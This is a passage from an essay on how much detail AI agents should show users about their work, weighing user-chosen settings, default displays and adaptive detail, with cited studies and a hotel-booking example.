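This calculation assumes that the acceptance rates would hold for a more accurate system, and they may well not. People who have seen a system succeed nine times out of ten would probably accept more of its answers, right and wrong. Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong because, with a nearly perfect system, even people who accepted everything would do well. The rates also come from a small sample, and the acceptance rate for right answers with traces is 76.0 per cent in another of the paper's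 tables, which would raise the 66 extra rejections to about 75. A company should repeat the calculation with its own users and error rate.

### Settings or good defaults?

Designers can let people choose how much detail they see, because people need different amounts. For instance, the default display worked badly for the Claude Code user with a screen reader. One builder whom Naik and colleagues interviewed had considered letting people hide replies below a confidence level of their choice. A setting can also help when one person's needs change, such as when a developer wants little detail until something breaks.

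But few people are likely to change such settings, since most participants in the experiment with Theta didn't even open a source. If the sentence about the Harbour appears only in a detailed mode, the company can say the information was available, but the traveller has no reason to turn that mode on and will still book the wrong hotel.

Showing everything by default is a poor solution too. In earlier research cited by Wu and colleagues, more detail about a run made the agent's behaviour harder to understand. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, suggests judging explanations by whether people can act on them. By that standard, the sentence about the Harbour belongs in the default display because it could change the booking, while the list of 31 pages can go behind a button.

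A product can also adjust the level of detail without asking the user. Liang and colleagues suggest considering screen size and whether the user is watching the agent or has left it to work. The drivers studied by Kirmayr and colleagues wanted fewer updates once the assistant had proved reliable. Cutting back seems sensible for routine progress reports, but less so for explanations of what the agent has assumed. An agent that has booked ten good city-centre hotels may still wrongly assume that the user wants another one when visiting their sister.

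Users should be able to choose how much of the agent's activity they see, but the product should always show rejected options and conflicts that could change their decision. It should also keep the underlying record, whatever display setting they choose, as far as privacy rules allow.
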